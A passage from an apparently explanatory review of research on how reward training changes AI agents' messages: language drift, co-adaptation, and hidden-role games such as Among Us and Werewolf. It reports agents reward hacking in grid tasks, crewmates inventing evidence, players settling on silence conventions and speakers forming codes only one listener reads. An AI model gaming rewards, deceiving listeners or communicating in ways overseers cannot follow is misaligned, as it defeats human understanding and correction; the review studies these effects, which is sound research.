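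The reward stage improved the language, as measured by the size and precision of its vocabulary. Speakers that could see the distractors used an average of 12.7 different words on the test colours before this stage and 34.5 after it, compared with 49 in the human data. The average range of colours that each word covered also moved closer to the human level.

To measure drift, the researchers compared the average colour the speaker used each word for with the average colour people used it for. The typical distance rose from 20.3 to 47.3, on a scale where black and white are 100 apart. Part of this increase may come from rarer words that the speakers hadn't used before, but familiar words changed too. A person who saw one green beside other greens called it "sage". For the same green, one speaker switched from "olive" to "purple" and another from "olive" to "gray".

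These words still depend on the target, so they don't form a shortcut lexicon, but they show that a larger vocabulary doesn't guarantee that outsiders can understand it. The task rewarded the agents for telling the colours apart, and "purple" worked as well as "olive" once the listener had learned which colour the speaker used it for.

The difficulty of the training rounds also affected the result. Some pairs trained only on easy rounds, in which the distractors looked nothing like the target and a broad word was enough to win. Others trained only on hard rounds, in which the colours were similar. People tend to choose more specific words in hard rounds, and so did the speakers before the reward stage. This tendency weakened in every group, most of all in the group trained only on easy rounds. That group used "pink" for a much broader range of colours than the group trained on hard rounds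 did.

### Information loss and co-adaptation loss

Rita and colleagues give a formula for their split between the loss from ambiguous messages and the loss from a listener that misreads them. In the reconstruction game, the total loss is the average of −log ρ(x | m), where ρ(x | m) is the probability that the listener gives to the true object x after the message m. With ρ* for the best possible listener, this splits into

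L = H(X | M) + E[ KL( ρ*(· | m) ‖ ρ(· | m) ) ].

H(X | M) is the *information loss*, the uncertainty about the object that even the best listener still has. The second term is the *co-adaptation loss*, the average distance between the best listener's beliefs and the actual listener's. The formula follows from writing −log ρ as −log ρ* + log(ρ*/ρ) and averaging each part.

For example, suppose there are four equally likely objects, and the speaker has a separate message for each of two objects but uses one shared message for the other two. The speaker sends the shared message half the time, and it leaves even the best listener with 1 bit of uncertainty, so the information loss is 0.5 bits. If the actual listener hears the shared message and assigns a probability of 75 percent to one object and 25 percent to the other, this adds a co-adaptation loss of about 0.1 bits, for a total of about 0.6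 bits.

The listener can reduce only the co-adaptation loss, because the information loss depends entirely on the speaker. The speaker can reduce both.

A similar split explains the rewards in the table. When the penalty for a wrong ejection is 1, both speakers could score 0.50 with the best listener, so the missing bit does not lower the reward they could achieve. The speaker that matches its words to the evidence falls 0.10 short. It loses 0.06 because the listener ejects the suspect too rarely after "I suspect", and 0.04 because the listener fails to eject the suspect one time in ten even after "I saw". Always saying "I saw" cuts the first loss to 0.01, which halves the total shortfall. The higher score comes entirely from adapting to a listener that misjudges the phrases.

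But adapting to the listener isn't always harmful. Rita and colleagues tested this with objects that had six attributes, each with ten possible values, and trained the agents on 4,000 of the million possible objects. To estimate the two losses, they froze the speaker and trained a new listener on its messages until the listener stopped improving. They took the new listener's loss as the information loss, and the original listener's additional loss as the co-adaptation loss.

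The information loss soon fell to almost zero on both familiar and new objects, so the messages identified even objects the speaker had never seen. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training objects but rose on new ones. The pair kept getting better at understanding each other's messages about the small set of training objects, while the original listener got worse at interpreting messages about other objects.

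Removing the co-adaptation term from the speaker's training lowered a new listener's accuracy on unseen objects by about 15 percentage points compared with the usual objective. Some pressure to be easy to understand helped the speaker develop a more regular code. Poor generalisation came from training the speaker with a listener that had overfitted to the training objects. When the researchers trained the speaker and its listener together continuously, as is usual, a new listener's accuracy on unseen objects was 58 percent. Accuracy rose to 95 percent when they restarted the speaker's listener after every speaker update and stopped its training before it overfitted.

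The improvement was smaller with photographs and plenty of training data. On the full set of celebrity faces, accuracy rose from 94 to 97 percent, but with only a hundredth of the pictures it rose from 39 to 69 percent. These speakers started without a human language, so the experiments don't directly measure how English words change. But they support the idea that a speaker can pick up a listener's quirks even when both agents share the goal of making every message clear.

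### Staying with the first strategy that pays

A speaker might still settle on a trigger word when a more informative strategy would earn more, because it finds the trigger word first. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied this kind of early commitment in a task without communication. They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to move around small grids described in text. The models received an observed reward, while a hidden score measured whether they did what the designer intended.

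In the Boat Race grid, the agent was supposed to complete laps of a track, but it was rewarded for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. Models of every size learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the observed reward reached about 22, while the hidden score ended near 0. The models had scored poorly on both measures before training, so the gap emerged during training.

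Çağatan and Zhao attribute the behaviour to insufficient exploration. A language model can interpret the grid well enough to find a nearby reward almost immediately, and training then reinforces that strategy before the model has explored alternatives. Their attempts to prevent this mostly failed. Giving separate credit to individual steps made no difference in the two grids where they tested it, and in another test a prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the same outcome. A small bonus for varied output didn't help, and a larger one made the models' output incoherent.

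Another, simpler explanation for the Boat Race results may be that the reward barely distinguished the intended behaviour from the shortcut. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model, completed laps without any training on the task and collected an observed reward of about 24, while the trained models got 22 from a single tile. The reward likewise barely distinguishes the two phrases when the listener always ejects the suspect.

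Island Navigation provides clearer evidence that a model can stay with a lower-scoring strategy. The agent had to reach a goal without stepping into water, and it lost a point for every step. Entering the water ended the episode, so an agent that drowned quickly lost fewer points than one that wandered. The smaller models learned to head for the water, although reaching the goal would have earned about 45 points. At 14 billion parameters, one training run found the goal, but the others did not find it reliably.

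None of these agents sent messages to a listener, so the comparison with trigger words is only an analogy. In the accusation game with heavy penalties for mistakes, a speaker that had settled on "I saw" would be in a similar position to the agent heading for the water. It would learn that "I suspect" earns more reward on weak evidence only after saying it often enough for the difference to show.

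## Evidence from language models trained on hidden-role games

Hidden-role games test the argument about trigger words more directly, because agents send messages and other players vote based on them. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play a text version of Among Us and described how the players' messages changed.

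In the game, four crewmates and one imposter move between the rooms of a small grid, and each player sees only its own room. The crewmates try to finish a set of tasks and can't see anything while working on one. The imposter tries to kill them. When a crewmate reports a body, every living player sends two messages of up to 20 tokens each, and then the players vote on whom to eject. The crewmates earn +1 if they eject the imposter or finish all the tasks, and −1 if only one of them is left alive with the imposter.

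The trained players all started from the 1.5-billion-parameter version of RWKV, an open language model. A game can run to tens of thousands of tokens per player, and the compute RWKV needs per token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

### A reward for changing beliefs

A win or a loss gives little information about whether a particular message helped. Sarkar and colleagues therefore added two training signals, both based on a survey. Before the discussion and between messages, they ask each living crewmate whom it would vote for and record the probability of each vote.

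The first signal is the *listening loss*:

L = −log π(q | τ)

Here q is a vote for the true imposter, and τ is everything the crewmate has seen and heard so far. The researchers know who the imposter is, so they can train the model directly on this prediction.

The second signal is a reward for the crewmate that has just spoken:

r = B(after) − B(before), where B = Σₖ πₖ(q | τₖ)

B is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates, including the speaker, assign to the true imposter. Suppose three crewmates are alive and assign probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 to the imposter. If a message changes these to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, B rises from 1.2 to 1.7 and the speaker earns 0.5.

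This reward increases when a message moves listeners' beliefs towards the truth, whether or not the message itself is true. If Red is the imposter, "I saw Red leaving the body" earns the same reward whether the speaker saw it or made it up, provided the listeners react in the same way. The speaker therefore has no reason to be honest about how it identified Red. It does have a reason to identify the imposter correctly, because a convincing accusation against an innocent player lowers the probability that listeners assign to Red, and with it the reward.

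The listening loss doesn't correct this. It is lowest when a crewmate's probabilities match how often each kind of message has correctly pointed to the imposter. If speakers usually name the right player, listeners should follow the name even when the accompanying evidence is false.

### Where the extra wins came from

Sarkar and colleagues compared their methods on a grid of four rooms with four tasks per crewmate. Untrained RWKV models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters each won less than 20 percent of games. Plain reinforcement learning, which used the game's rewards and a KL penalty, did significantly better, but it didn't teach the crewmates to find the imposter. Even when training started from a model that could already do this, the crewmates soon lost the ability and were equally likely to vote for any player.

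Adding the listening loss greatly raised the win rate, and the full method, which used both signals, won twice as often as plain reinforcement learning. The speaking reward contributed relatively little to this gain. According to the researchers, crewmates trained without that reward already shared their suspicions, so better listening was enough to make the discussions useful.

Most of the improvement over plain reinforcement learning therefore came from training the listeners. It is hard to tell how much the speaking reward changed the messages, because the paper mainly compares the full method's messages with those of the untrained model.

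The first imposters were frozen, so crewmates might have won with tricks that would fail against a cleverer opponent. Sarkar and colleagues then alternated between training imposters and crewmates. They reversed the speaking reward for imposters, rewarding them for moving beliefs away from the truth. The crewmates' win rate settled between 0.51 and 0.56, depending on the training run.

These imposters learned to blame someone else in the same style as crewmates. Crewmates who hadn't witnessed the murder tended to support other players' claims, sometimes including the imposter's. The "I saw" example suggests that listeners learn to discount a phrase that a culprit abuses, so one might have expected accusations to stop working altogether.

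One possible reason they didn't is that crewmates outnumber the imposter. Suppose three crewmates and the imposter are alive and everyone accuses somebody. If crewmates are right 70 percent of the time and the imposter always blames an innocent player, the accusations a crewmate hears from the other three players are right about 47 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for a blind guess. A listener that can't tell who is lying therefore does better by following accusations than by ignoring them, and the imposter benefits because the listener follows its accusations too.

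### What the trained crewmates wrote

The untrained model's messages were mostly unfocused and often invented a wider story around the game. Trained crewmates often accused the imposter directly or at least named it. Sarkar and colleagues report that naming a player generally made the others more likely to vote against that player.

The crewmates also wrote sentences that resembled the game's own descriptions of events. If a body lay in Room (0,1), one might write "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)" to suggest that Green was fleeing. Some of these reports were false. According to the researchers, crewmates often made up evidence and said whatever was most convincing to get enough votes against the correct imposter.

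In five of the six discussions in the paper's appendix, somebody states that a named player is the imposter, with wording such as "I believe Player Red is the Imposter." Crewmates and imposters both use this wording. In one discussion, two crewmates repeat "The Imposter is Player Green" without any evidence, and the group correctly ejects Green.

In another example, a crewmate claims that Red killed Blue, although the body is Purple's and Blue is still taking part in the discussion. Even so, Red is the imposter, and the others vote Red out. The researchers present a further example as one where agents share evidence they observed, but it ends in a three-way tie, so nobody leaves the game.

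These discussions show that a false report can accompany a correct accusation, but six chosen examples can't show how common this is. The researchers describe the lies as happening "sometimes" and "often". They did not publish counts of words or phrases before and after training, the share of claims that were true, or the number of votes that naming a player attracts. Sentences such as "I believe Player Red is the Imposter" may therefore have become trigger phrases, but the name in them may well have depended on what the speaker had seen. The invented sightings are better candidates for a shortcut vocabulary because they don't depend on a real observation.

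The reward may not have caused even the false reports of sightings. Sarkar and colleagues say it is unclear whether unsupported statements come from the small models' poor recall of events or would persist in larger models. The untrained model also invented things, and without a count from before training, we can't tell whether the reward made false reports more common.

### Random tokens, silence and action tokens

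The researchers also describe three ways in which training damaged the discussions before they adjusted it.

When the KL penalty was too weak, every model trained by reinforcement learning stopped writing natural language after a few rounds of training and wrote random tokens instead. Performance also stopped improving. The gibberish brought no advantage, so this was not a case of scores rising as language deteriorated.

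The only published measurement of the models' general language ability comes from models trained on the listening loss alone. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's perplexity rose from 6.2 to 7.3. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so this is a small decline in language ability. Sarkar and colleagues don't report LAMBADA results for the crewmates that had learned to speak.

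The second failure did raise the score. When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to send only blank lines. The imposter was then the only player who spoke, and everyone voted to eject the speaker. Some crewmates also learned to wait in the starting room, where they could witness the murder or vote out anyone who left. These strategies won nearly every game in the first round of training.

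Within this group, silence identified a player as a crewmate. But the convention would fail if the imposter learned to keep quiet too, or if one crewmate didn't share it. This is an extreme case of co-adaptation, since an outsider reading the discussion learns nothing about the murder.

To prevent this, the researchers made one crewmate a frozen model trained only on the listening loss. This crewmate kept talking, so voting against whoever spoke was no longer a safe rule. The other crewmates had to use messages that a player who didn't share their private convention could understand.

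The third failure arose because each game action, such as "go north" or "report body", has its own token. Rewarding good actions made these tokens more probable everywhere, and they began to appear in the discussions. The solution was an extra loss for predicting the next observation, which kept training the model on ordinary sentences.

This solution makes the invented evidence harder to interpret. A typical observation in the game reads "You see Player Green leaving to room 2", and Sarkar and colleagues say the extra loss helped the models match such patterns in their own messages. A crewmate that wrote about Green leaving a room may have been repeating the most familiar kind of sentence rather than choosing one because it was persuasive.

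### When talking doesn't pay

A player can also stop saying anything useful even when its team has no shared convention. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports this in Avalon, where a good team tries to complete missions and a hidden evil team tries to sabotage them. If the good team succeeds, an evil player called the Assassin can still win the game for the evil team by guessing which opponent is Merlin, who knows the players' allegiances.

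The researchers trained one player among fixed language models, with a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise. When the trained player always had the same role, only the Assassin improved steadily. Its responses became much shorter as its reward rose. It often just agreed briefly during missions and votes and saved its effort for the final guess.

The Assassin's talk became less informative because its reward depended mostly on that guess. These agreements aren't clear examples of trigger words, since nothing in the paper suggests they made other players take any particular action. An evil player also has good reasons to reveal little, so the short replies may be good strategy.

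Rewarding only the final outcome worked poorly for most roles and games. In Werewolf, where hidden wolves kill villagers and the players vote to remove suspects, the average reward reached about 0.88 but had fallen to about 0.38 by the end of training. In Avalon with changing roles, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39. A win depends on many messages and votes, and on other players' mistakes, so it was hard to tell from the reward which messages had helped. A speaker may fail to learn trigger words simply because the reward is too noisy to show which words work.

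### How accusations affect listeners

A reward can favour accusations regardless of their truth only if listeners respond to them even when they come from a liar. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in Werewolf by testing how 40 settings of openly available models, from 1 to 120 billion parameters, reacted to 1,224 messages from 200 games between language models. None of the models had been trained on the game.

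Each model took the role of a player on the village team. It first rated how likely the accuser and the accused were to be wolves, from −3 (confident that the player is a villager) to +3 (confident that the player is a wolf). After reading the message, it reported how much each belief had changed, also from −3 to +3. The table gives the average change in suspicion of the accused. Soft suspicions suggest that a player might be a wolf, while direct accusations state it.

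| Accuser's true team | Soft suspicion | Direct accusation | Trusted accuser | Neutral accuser | Distrusted accuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Wolf | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

Direct accusations moved beliefs at least twice as far as soft ones. When the listener already trusted the accuser, a wolf's messages were as persuasive as a villager's. Accusing somebody also made the accuser look more innocent on average. After a wolf made a direct accusation, suspicion of that wolf fell by 0.34.

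A wolf trained against these listeners could therefore gain in two ways from a false accusation. It would gain less against better listeners. When models with at least 30 billion parameters already distrusted a wolf, its messages lowered suspicion of the accused by 0.12 and raised suspicion of the wolf by 0.47. A speaker would have to earn such a listener's trust before a false accusation could help.

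The comparison between soft and direct messages doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Yang and colleagues used messages as the players had written them, and players with stronger evidence may have been more likely to make direct accusations. Deleting or replacing only the accusing phrase would separate the effect of the wording from that of the evidence. The listeners also saw their own earlier ratings before reporting a shift, which may have anchored their answers.

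### Training messages to influence the next player

If listeners respond to accusations this readily, a designer can reward the response itself. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Stackelberg Speaker*, did so with a model that rewrites another model's messages. For each turn, the original model writes three replies it would like to hear from the next player and three it wouldn't. The rewriter's reward for a message u is

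R(u) = Σₖ log P(dₖ | u) − Σₖ log P(nₖ | u)

where the dₖ are the desired replies and the nₖ the undesired ones. A frozen partner, Qwen2.5-72B, supplies the probabilities, given the state of the game and the next player's secret role. If a rewritten message makes one desired reply ten times as likely and changes nothing else, its reward rises by about 2.3.

Unlike the speaking reward in Among Us, this reward doesn't depend on who the culprit is. A villager can earn it by leading the next player to suspect the wrong person, and a werewolf can earn it by lying. The only constraints on the wording are a KL penalty and an instruction to stay natural and true to the role.

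The rewriter was a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. When every player on a team used it, the win rate in Werewolf rose from 18 to 52 percent for villagers and from 80 to 88 percent for werewolves. Asking the untrained model to make messages more persuasive gave villagers a win rate of 22 percent, so training achieved much more than the instruction. In a larger set of 500 games with mixed teams, the trained agent's win rate rose only from 17.5 to 22.6 percent as a villager and from 79.0 to 82.1 percent as a werewolf.

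The rewriter also affected players other than the model that had supplied the reward. The other players in these matches ran on Gemini-2.5-Flash. Zhang, Ye and colleagues also had 16 volunteers play five games each, with one person among six agents. The rewriter reduced the number of human votes a simple agent received from 1.58 to 1.08 per game, and the number a stronger agent received from 0.54 to 0.39. The sample was small, and the paper gives no margins of error.

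None of the listeners trained with the rewriter, so its success can't come from a private code like the silent crewmates' convention. Its wording must influence readers who already know English, which could be due to clearer reasoning or to a set of trigger words. The win rates don't show which explanation is correct.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues rewarded influence more directly. In One Night Werewolf, a short version of the game, they trained the Minion, a player who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf escapes. The Minion chose an innocent player and earned reward when the others voted for that player instead of the werewolf. They report that between the first 20 training steps and the last 20, votes for the chosen target increased by 28.7 percent for DeepSeek-7B, 11.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and between 2.1 and 5.8 percent for three other models.

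The Minion's accusation had to point away from the real werewolf, so the model was rewarded for misleading the group, which is a legitimate way to play the role. The results show that training can make false accusations more effective. They also varied between models, which shows that models don't always learn to mislead, even when they are rewarded for it.

The same researchers came closer to isolating a message's effect in Avalon by having the other players vote on a proposed team before and after reading the trained agent's message. Across five models, the agent got its intended result between 10.6 and 21.3 percent more often at the end of training than at the beginning. This method can measure the effect of the whole message but can't identify which words caused it.

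### Teams made of one model

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues saw much larger improvements when they trained a whole side together. Their reward combined correct guesses about hidden roles, success in influencing votes, and useful events such as voting out an opponent. The win rate rose from about 25 percent to nearly 100 percent in six-player Werewolf, and from about 10 percent to between 95 and 100 percent with nine players. In Avalon, it rose from near zero to between 65 and 75 percent.

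The reward did not include winning, and the researchers treat the win rate as an independent check. In Werewolf, though, villagers win by removing wolves, so a reward for voting out opponents is close to a reward for winning.

They also tested the nine-player team against wolves run by nine different models. The team won between 72 and 96 percent of 100 games against each, so its methods did not depend on one opponent. But one trained model still controlled all the villagers, so the test did not measure how well they would play with new partners.

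If every villager comes from one model and every wolf from another, the villagers could win by voting out players who write differently. Sarkar and colleagues froze one crewmate in Among Us partly to rule out that kind of strategy. The nine-player results suggest that the villagers weren't relying on a style difference that perfectly identified the wolves. Their guesses about who the wolves were scored between 0.52 and 0.64 on F1, a measure that combines missed wolves and false suspicions and equals 1 when there are neither. A less reliable difference in style could still have helped them.

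High win rates can also come from opponents' mistakes. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a report by the organisers and participants of a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, found at least one error in 50.3 percent of the final-stage games of Secret Mafia, a game similar to Werewolf. Most of these errors were invalid moves. The report concludes that the rankings partly reflected how well agents survived other players' errors, so a high rank was weak evidence of skill in discussion.

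Several teams in the competition also reported that their models were reluctant to lie outright when playing the mafia. They blamed earlier training on human feedback, which had favoured truthful answers. Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates started from a model without that training, which may be one reason they invented evidence so freely.

### Message length and repetition

The only statistic Zhang, Zhai and colleagues report about their trained players' messages is length, which follows no consistent pattern. Qwen2.5-7B's messages grew much longer in all four repeated runs as the Minion learned to redirect votes. Qwen3-4B's and GLM-4-9B's messages changed little in length. In the team-approval task, DeepSeek-7B became more influential with shorter messages. Zhang, Ye and colleagues say their training tended to lengthen messages, probably by adding rhetorical detail, but they give no figures.

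Length alone reveals little about trigger words, because a single phrase can decide the vote however much filler surrounds it.

The 2026 experiment also included blind ratings of complete nine-player games on a scale from 1 to 5. Training raised the average score for influence and coordination from 1.54 to 2.70 and for strategic correctness from 1.21 to 2.38. The score for human-like play rose only from 1.64 to 2.00, a difference that was not statistically significant in the matched comparison. The paper describes the raters as human but also mentions a "scalable evaluator" that overlapped with one of the opponent models, which suggests that a language model supplied some of the ratings.

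Zhang, Zhai and colleagues noticed that trained agents could still produce repetitive accusations and mechanically structured messages. The untrained agents may have repeated themselves just as much. Without counts of phrases before and after training, the paper can't show whether these accusations became part of a shortcut vocabulary. The researchers acknowledge that their agents may have succeeded through evidence, clarity, repetition, confidence or quirks of particular models, and that only controlled changes to the messages could separate these causes.

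## Evidence from speakers trained with fixed and with learning listeners

Hidden-role games involve so many players, messages and votes that it is hard to tell why a message worked. Games with one speaker, one listener and a known right answer make it easier to find where a trained speaker's language goes wrong. The speaker may learn to exploit the habits of a frozen listener or, if the listener is also learning, the two may adapt to each other until outsiders can no longer follow them.

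Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and used small networks that knew far less English than current language models. Two later experiments, from 2025 and 2026, started from pretrained language models. The right answer changes from round to round in all of these games, so the experiments can show how a task reward changes wording and meaning, but not how a speaker comes to repeat "I saw it" in every round.

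### A translation game with two agents

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, turned translation into a communication game. The speaker reads a French sentence and writes an English one, which the listener has to translate into German without seeing the French. The speaker is trained with REINFORCE, and its reward is the log probability that the listener assigns to the correct German sentence. The listener learns from the correct German sentences by supervised training. Both agents were first trained to translate TED talks, then played the game with picture captions.

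Each caption exists in all three languages, so the researchers could compare every English message with a human caption that the agents did not see during the game. They scored the English and German translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many words and short phrases a text shares with a human translation. German BLEU measures task success, and a fall in English BLEU indicates drift.

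| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the TED talks | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the listener learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both learn, with a picture reward | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both learn, with a language-model reward | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| Both learn, with both extra rewards | 24.75 | 28.08 |

When both agents learned from the task alone, the German score rose by about 8 points and the English score fell by more than half. Most of the German improvement didn't require any drift, though, because the listener gained 6 points even with the speaker frozen, probably in part by adapting to captions after training on TED talks. The drift that damaged the English therefore added only about 2 more points to the German score.

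The drifted messages still helped the listener. One caption described an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. The speaker wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times. The listener's German sentence described an older man in a black shirt, not a jacket, looking at the table.

Another speaker wrote "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 test captions that mentioned a child. Nothing in the training data linked the two words, so the agents must have settled on the new meaning while they played.

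### Which words the speakers overused

When the speaker was trained on the task reward alone, its vocabulary grew from 2,867 different tokens to 3,197 across all the test captions, so a task reward does not always drive a speaker towards a few effective words. The speaker used the most common English words much less often. Lee and colleagues suggest that these words do little to distinguish one sentence from another.

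At the same time, individual messages became more repetitive, with the average number of different tokens in each falling from 12.0 to 9.2. Nothing in the reward encouraged the speaker to end a message, and it tended to keep repeating the same token until the researchers limited each message to the length of the French sentence.

The vocabulary did shrink, to 2,438 tokens, when the researchers also rewarded the speaker for writing probable English, as measured by a separate language model. But the speaker overproduced frequent tokens, notably quotation marks, which are common in the text used to train language models but rare in captions.

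This extra reward restored English grammar better than content. On sentences from TED talks, the researchers checked how often the speaker used a word that appeared in the human translation. When they added the language-model reward, the rate rose from 22 to 55 percent for "to", but only from 38 to 39 percent for nouns, and it fell from 32 to 21 percent for adjectives. The speaker now described the man at the table as "a old man in a jacket" and left out that the jacket was black.

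The speaker received the picture reward when an image-search model could match its message to the captioned picture. This reward alone hardly improved the English score. Combined with the language-model reward, it raised the rate for nouns to 43 percent and for adjectives to 33 percent, and it kept word frequencies closest to the original speaker's.

Training therefore doesn't always make speakers rely on a few words, and in this game they did so because of the reward for probable English. The overused words also don't look like trigger words, because nothing suggests that a quotation mark changed the listener's translation.

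### Accurate captions that favour the trained listener

The translation game has no human listeners, so it can't measure how much a person would understand. Lazaridou and colleagues tested human understanding in their picture game. With a speaker that had only learned to write captions, the listener trained alongside it chose correctly on 77 percent of the harder pairs of pictures, and people did so on 78 percent.

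A speaker trained on both captions and the task reward reached 94 percent success with its own listener, but its success with people fell to 71 percent. A KL penalty did not prevent the problem. A caption model fine-tuned on the reward with this penalty scored 79 percent with its listener and 69 percent with people.

Poor English could explain these gaps, since both speakers had become less fluent and less accurate, but it can't explain the results for the speaker that chose among human-written captions. When training changed only how this speaker chose, its listener succeeded 88 percent of the time and people 92 percent. When training also changed the network the speaker used to process pictures, the listener succeeded 92 percent of the time and people 90 percent. When the listener's picture network learned too, the listener succeeded 96 percent of the time and people 88 percent.

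The listener went from 4 points behind people to 8 points ahead as the agents gained more freedom to adapt. Two thirds of that change came from the listener's improvement and one third from people's decline. The decline is less certain, because a drop from 92 to 88 percent could be partly chance if each human figure rests on about 400 choices, as in the main experiment. The listener's improvement is clearer evidence that the pair had found something in the captions that people didn't use.

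### Seeded iterated learning

One way to limit this kind of adaptation is to let agents drift for a while and then pass on only part of what they have learned. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Start with a speaker and a listener that already know the language. These are the students.
2. Copy them to make a pair of teachers, and train the teachers together on the task.
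3. Let the teacher speaker write its most probable message for many different inputs, and train the student speaker to imitate these messages for a limited number of steps.
4. Freeze the student speaker and train the student listener to do the task with the new messages.
5. Copy the updated students to make new teachers, and repeat.

The idea comes from research on how languages evolve. When each generation learns a language from a limited number of examples, regular patterns survive more easily than exceptions. The student already knows English, so a short period of imitation should teach it the changes that help in many sentences but few of the pair's peculiar habits.

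Lu and colleagues tested seeded iterated learning in the translation game. Instead of REINFORCE, they used a method that passes the listener's error signal back through the words to the speaker. Drift appeared with this method too, so it isn't specific to REINFORCE. Ordinary joint training raised German BLEU from 15.7 to 27.1 but lowered English BLEU from 29.4 to 14.5. Seeded iterated learning raised German BLEU to 28.3 and left English BLEU at 29.4.

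Their evidence supports the proposed mechanism. In most rounds, a language model assigned higher probability to the student's messages than to those of the teacher the student had imitated. When the researchers stopped the procedure partway through and continued with ordinary joint training, English quality dropped sharply while the German kept improving. The pressure to drift had therefore persisted, and each round of imitation had to correct the drift again.

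A simpler remedy did nearly as well. When the speaker kept training on its original human translations during the game, with equal weight on the translations and the task, German reached 27.4 and English 29.7. Putting more weight on the translations improved English slightly but reduced German to 24.6. Seeded iterated learning doesn't need the original translations during the game, which is an advantage if they are scarce or unlike the task.

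Some bad messages also don't show up in the average scores. For a man cooking burgers on a black grill, the student speaker wrote "a man doing the datadon a black barbecue". Lu and colleagues found that rare words still caused drift. They also asked 22 people to compare pairs of translations. People preferred seeded iterated learning to the original speaker 60 percent of the time when they could see the French, and 41 percent of the time when they saw only the English. The procedure clearly prevented the collapse of English, but it may not have improved it, since neither difference was statistically significant.

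### The same speakers with a frozen listener

None of these translation experiments trained a speaker with a frozen listener, so they can't separate the speaker's adaptation from the listener's. Lazaridou and colleagues compared frozen and learning listeners, using four kinds of speaker. Two kinds changed their caption model during training. The other two left it unchanged, drew 20 captions from it and learned only which one to send. One of these chose by predicting which picture a listener would pick after each caption.

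The table shows the percentage of correct choices on the harder pairs. "Joint" means that the speaker trained with a learning listener.

| Speaker | Joint: own listener | Joint: frozen listener | Joint: people | Trained with frozen listener: that listener | Trained with frozen listener: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on reward, with KL penalty | 79 | 77 | 69 | 81 | 75 |
| Learns from captions and reward together | 94 | 71 | 71 | 80 | 68 |
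| Chooses among 20 captions | 92 | 81 | 81 | 93 | 86 |
| Chooses by predicting the listener | 83 | 84 | 86 | 88 | 87 |

Freezing the listener narrowed the largest gap between the training listener and people from 23 points to 12. People also did better with two of the speakers, by 5 and 6 points, but no better with the speaker that learned from captions and reward together.

The frozen listener scored the same as people until speakers trained on its responses. With the speaker that chose among 20 captions, both scored 81 percent after joint training. After the speaker trained on the frozen listener's responses, the listener scored 93 percent and people scored 86. With the speaker that learned from captions and reward together, both started at 71 percent, but the listener ended at 80 and people at 68. The listener had not changed, so the speakers must have learned to suit its particular way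 of interpreting captions.

In the terms of Rita and colleagues, freezing the listener doesn't remove the co-adaptation loss, but leaves only the speaker able to reduce it.

Results for the speaker that predicted the listener's choice show that a large gap between people's scores and the listener's isn't inevitable. After joint training, people did at least as well as its listener, and with the frozen listener they did only one point worse. The speaker's caption model never changed, and to choose a caption, it had to take into account how well the caption fitted each picture.

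### A frozen listener that is confident about nonsense

The speakers in the picture game mostly used recognisable captions. A speaker with more freedom can find messages that a frozen listener has never seen but still interprets confidently. Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, showed this with pictures of coloured shapes.

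The researchers first trained listeners on correct descriptions such as "blue circle" and then froze them. A speaker saw one target and two distractors and learned to write whatever made one of these listeners most likely to pick the target. Unlike the speakers in the translation game, it had no human descriptions to imitate. They then tested the speaker on new pictures, both with its training listener and with other listeners that had learned from separate sets of correct descriptions.

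The result depended on how many tokens the speaker could use. With a vocabulary of 15 tokens for shapes and colours, the speaker scored 90 percent on new pictures with its training listener and 80 percent with new listeners. With about 51,000 tokens, taken from the language model GPT-2, it scored 94 percent with its training listener and 36 percent with new ones. Random guessing gives 33 percent. Only 1 percent of the tokens it used from this larger vocabulary were also in the vocabulary of shapes and colours.

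The speaker had found a code that only one listener could read, even though that listener never learned from it. A private code can therefore develop when only the speaker adapts.

Wang and colleagues traced the problem to calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chances of being right. A listener that receives a meaningless message should give each of the three pictures a probability of about one third. Their listener was instead almost certain of one picture. Training then reinforced the meaningless messages that made it certain of the correct picture.

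One solution was to average the probabilities from several listeners. Suppose there are three pictures, and a nonsense word makes each of three listeners 98 percent sure of a different one. The average gives every picture a probability of one third, so the word earns the speaker no more than a random guess would. For "blue circle", the listeners agree and the average stays high. The speaker can no longer exploit an error unique to one listener, but it can still exploit an error they all share.

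With 30 listeners, the gap between training listeners and new ones closed. The share of the speaker's tokens about shapes and colours rose to 48 percent, so about half were still irrelevant. The relevant words were often repeated. The new listeners had learned from the same kind of descriptions as the training listeners, so success with them doesn't show that people would understand the messages.

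A version that needed less computation ran a single listener many times, switching off random parts of its network on each run, a technique called dropout. It failed, as the variants remained confident about nonsense, perhaps because they came from one trained network and behaved too similarly. Adding listeners is therefore not enough unless they disagree about unfamiliar messages.

### Summaries for a frozen question-answerer

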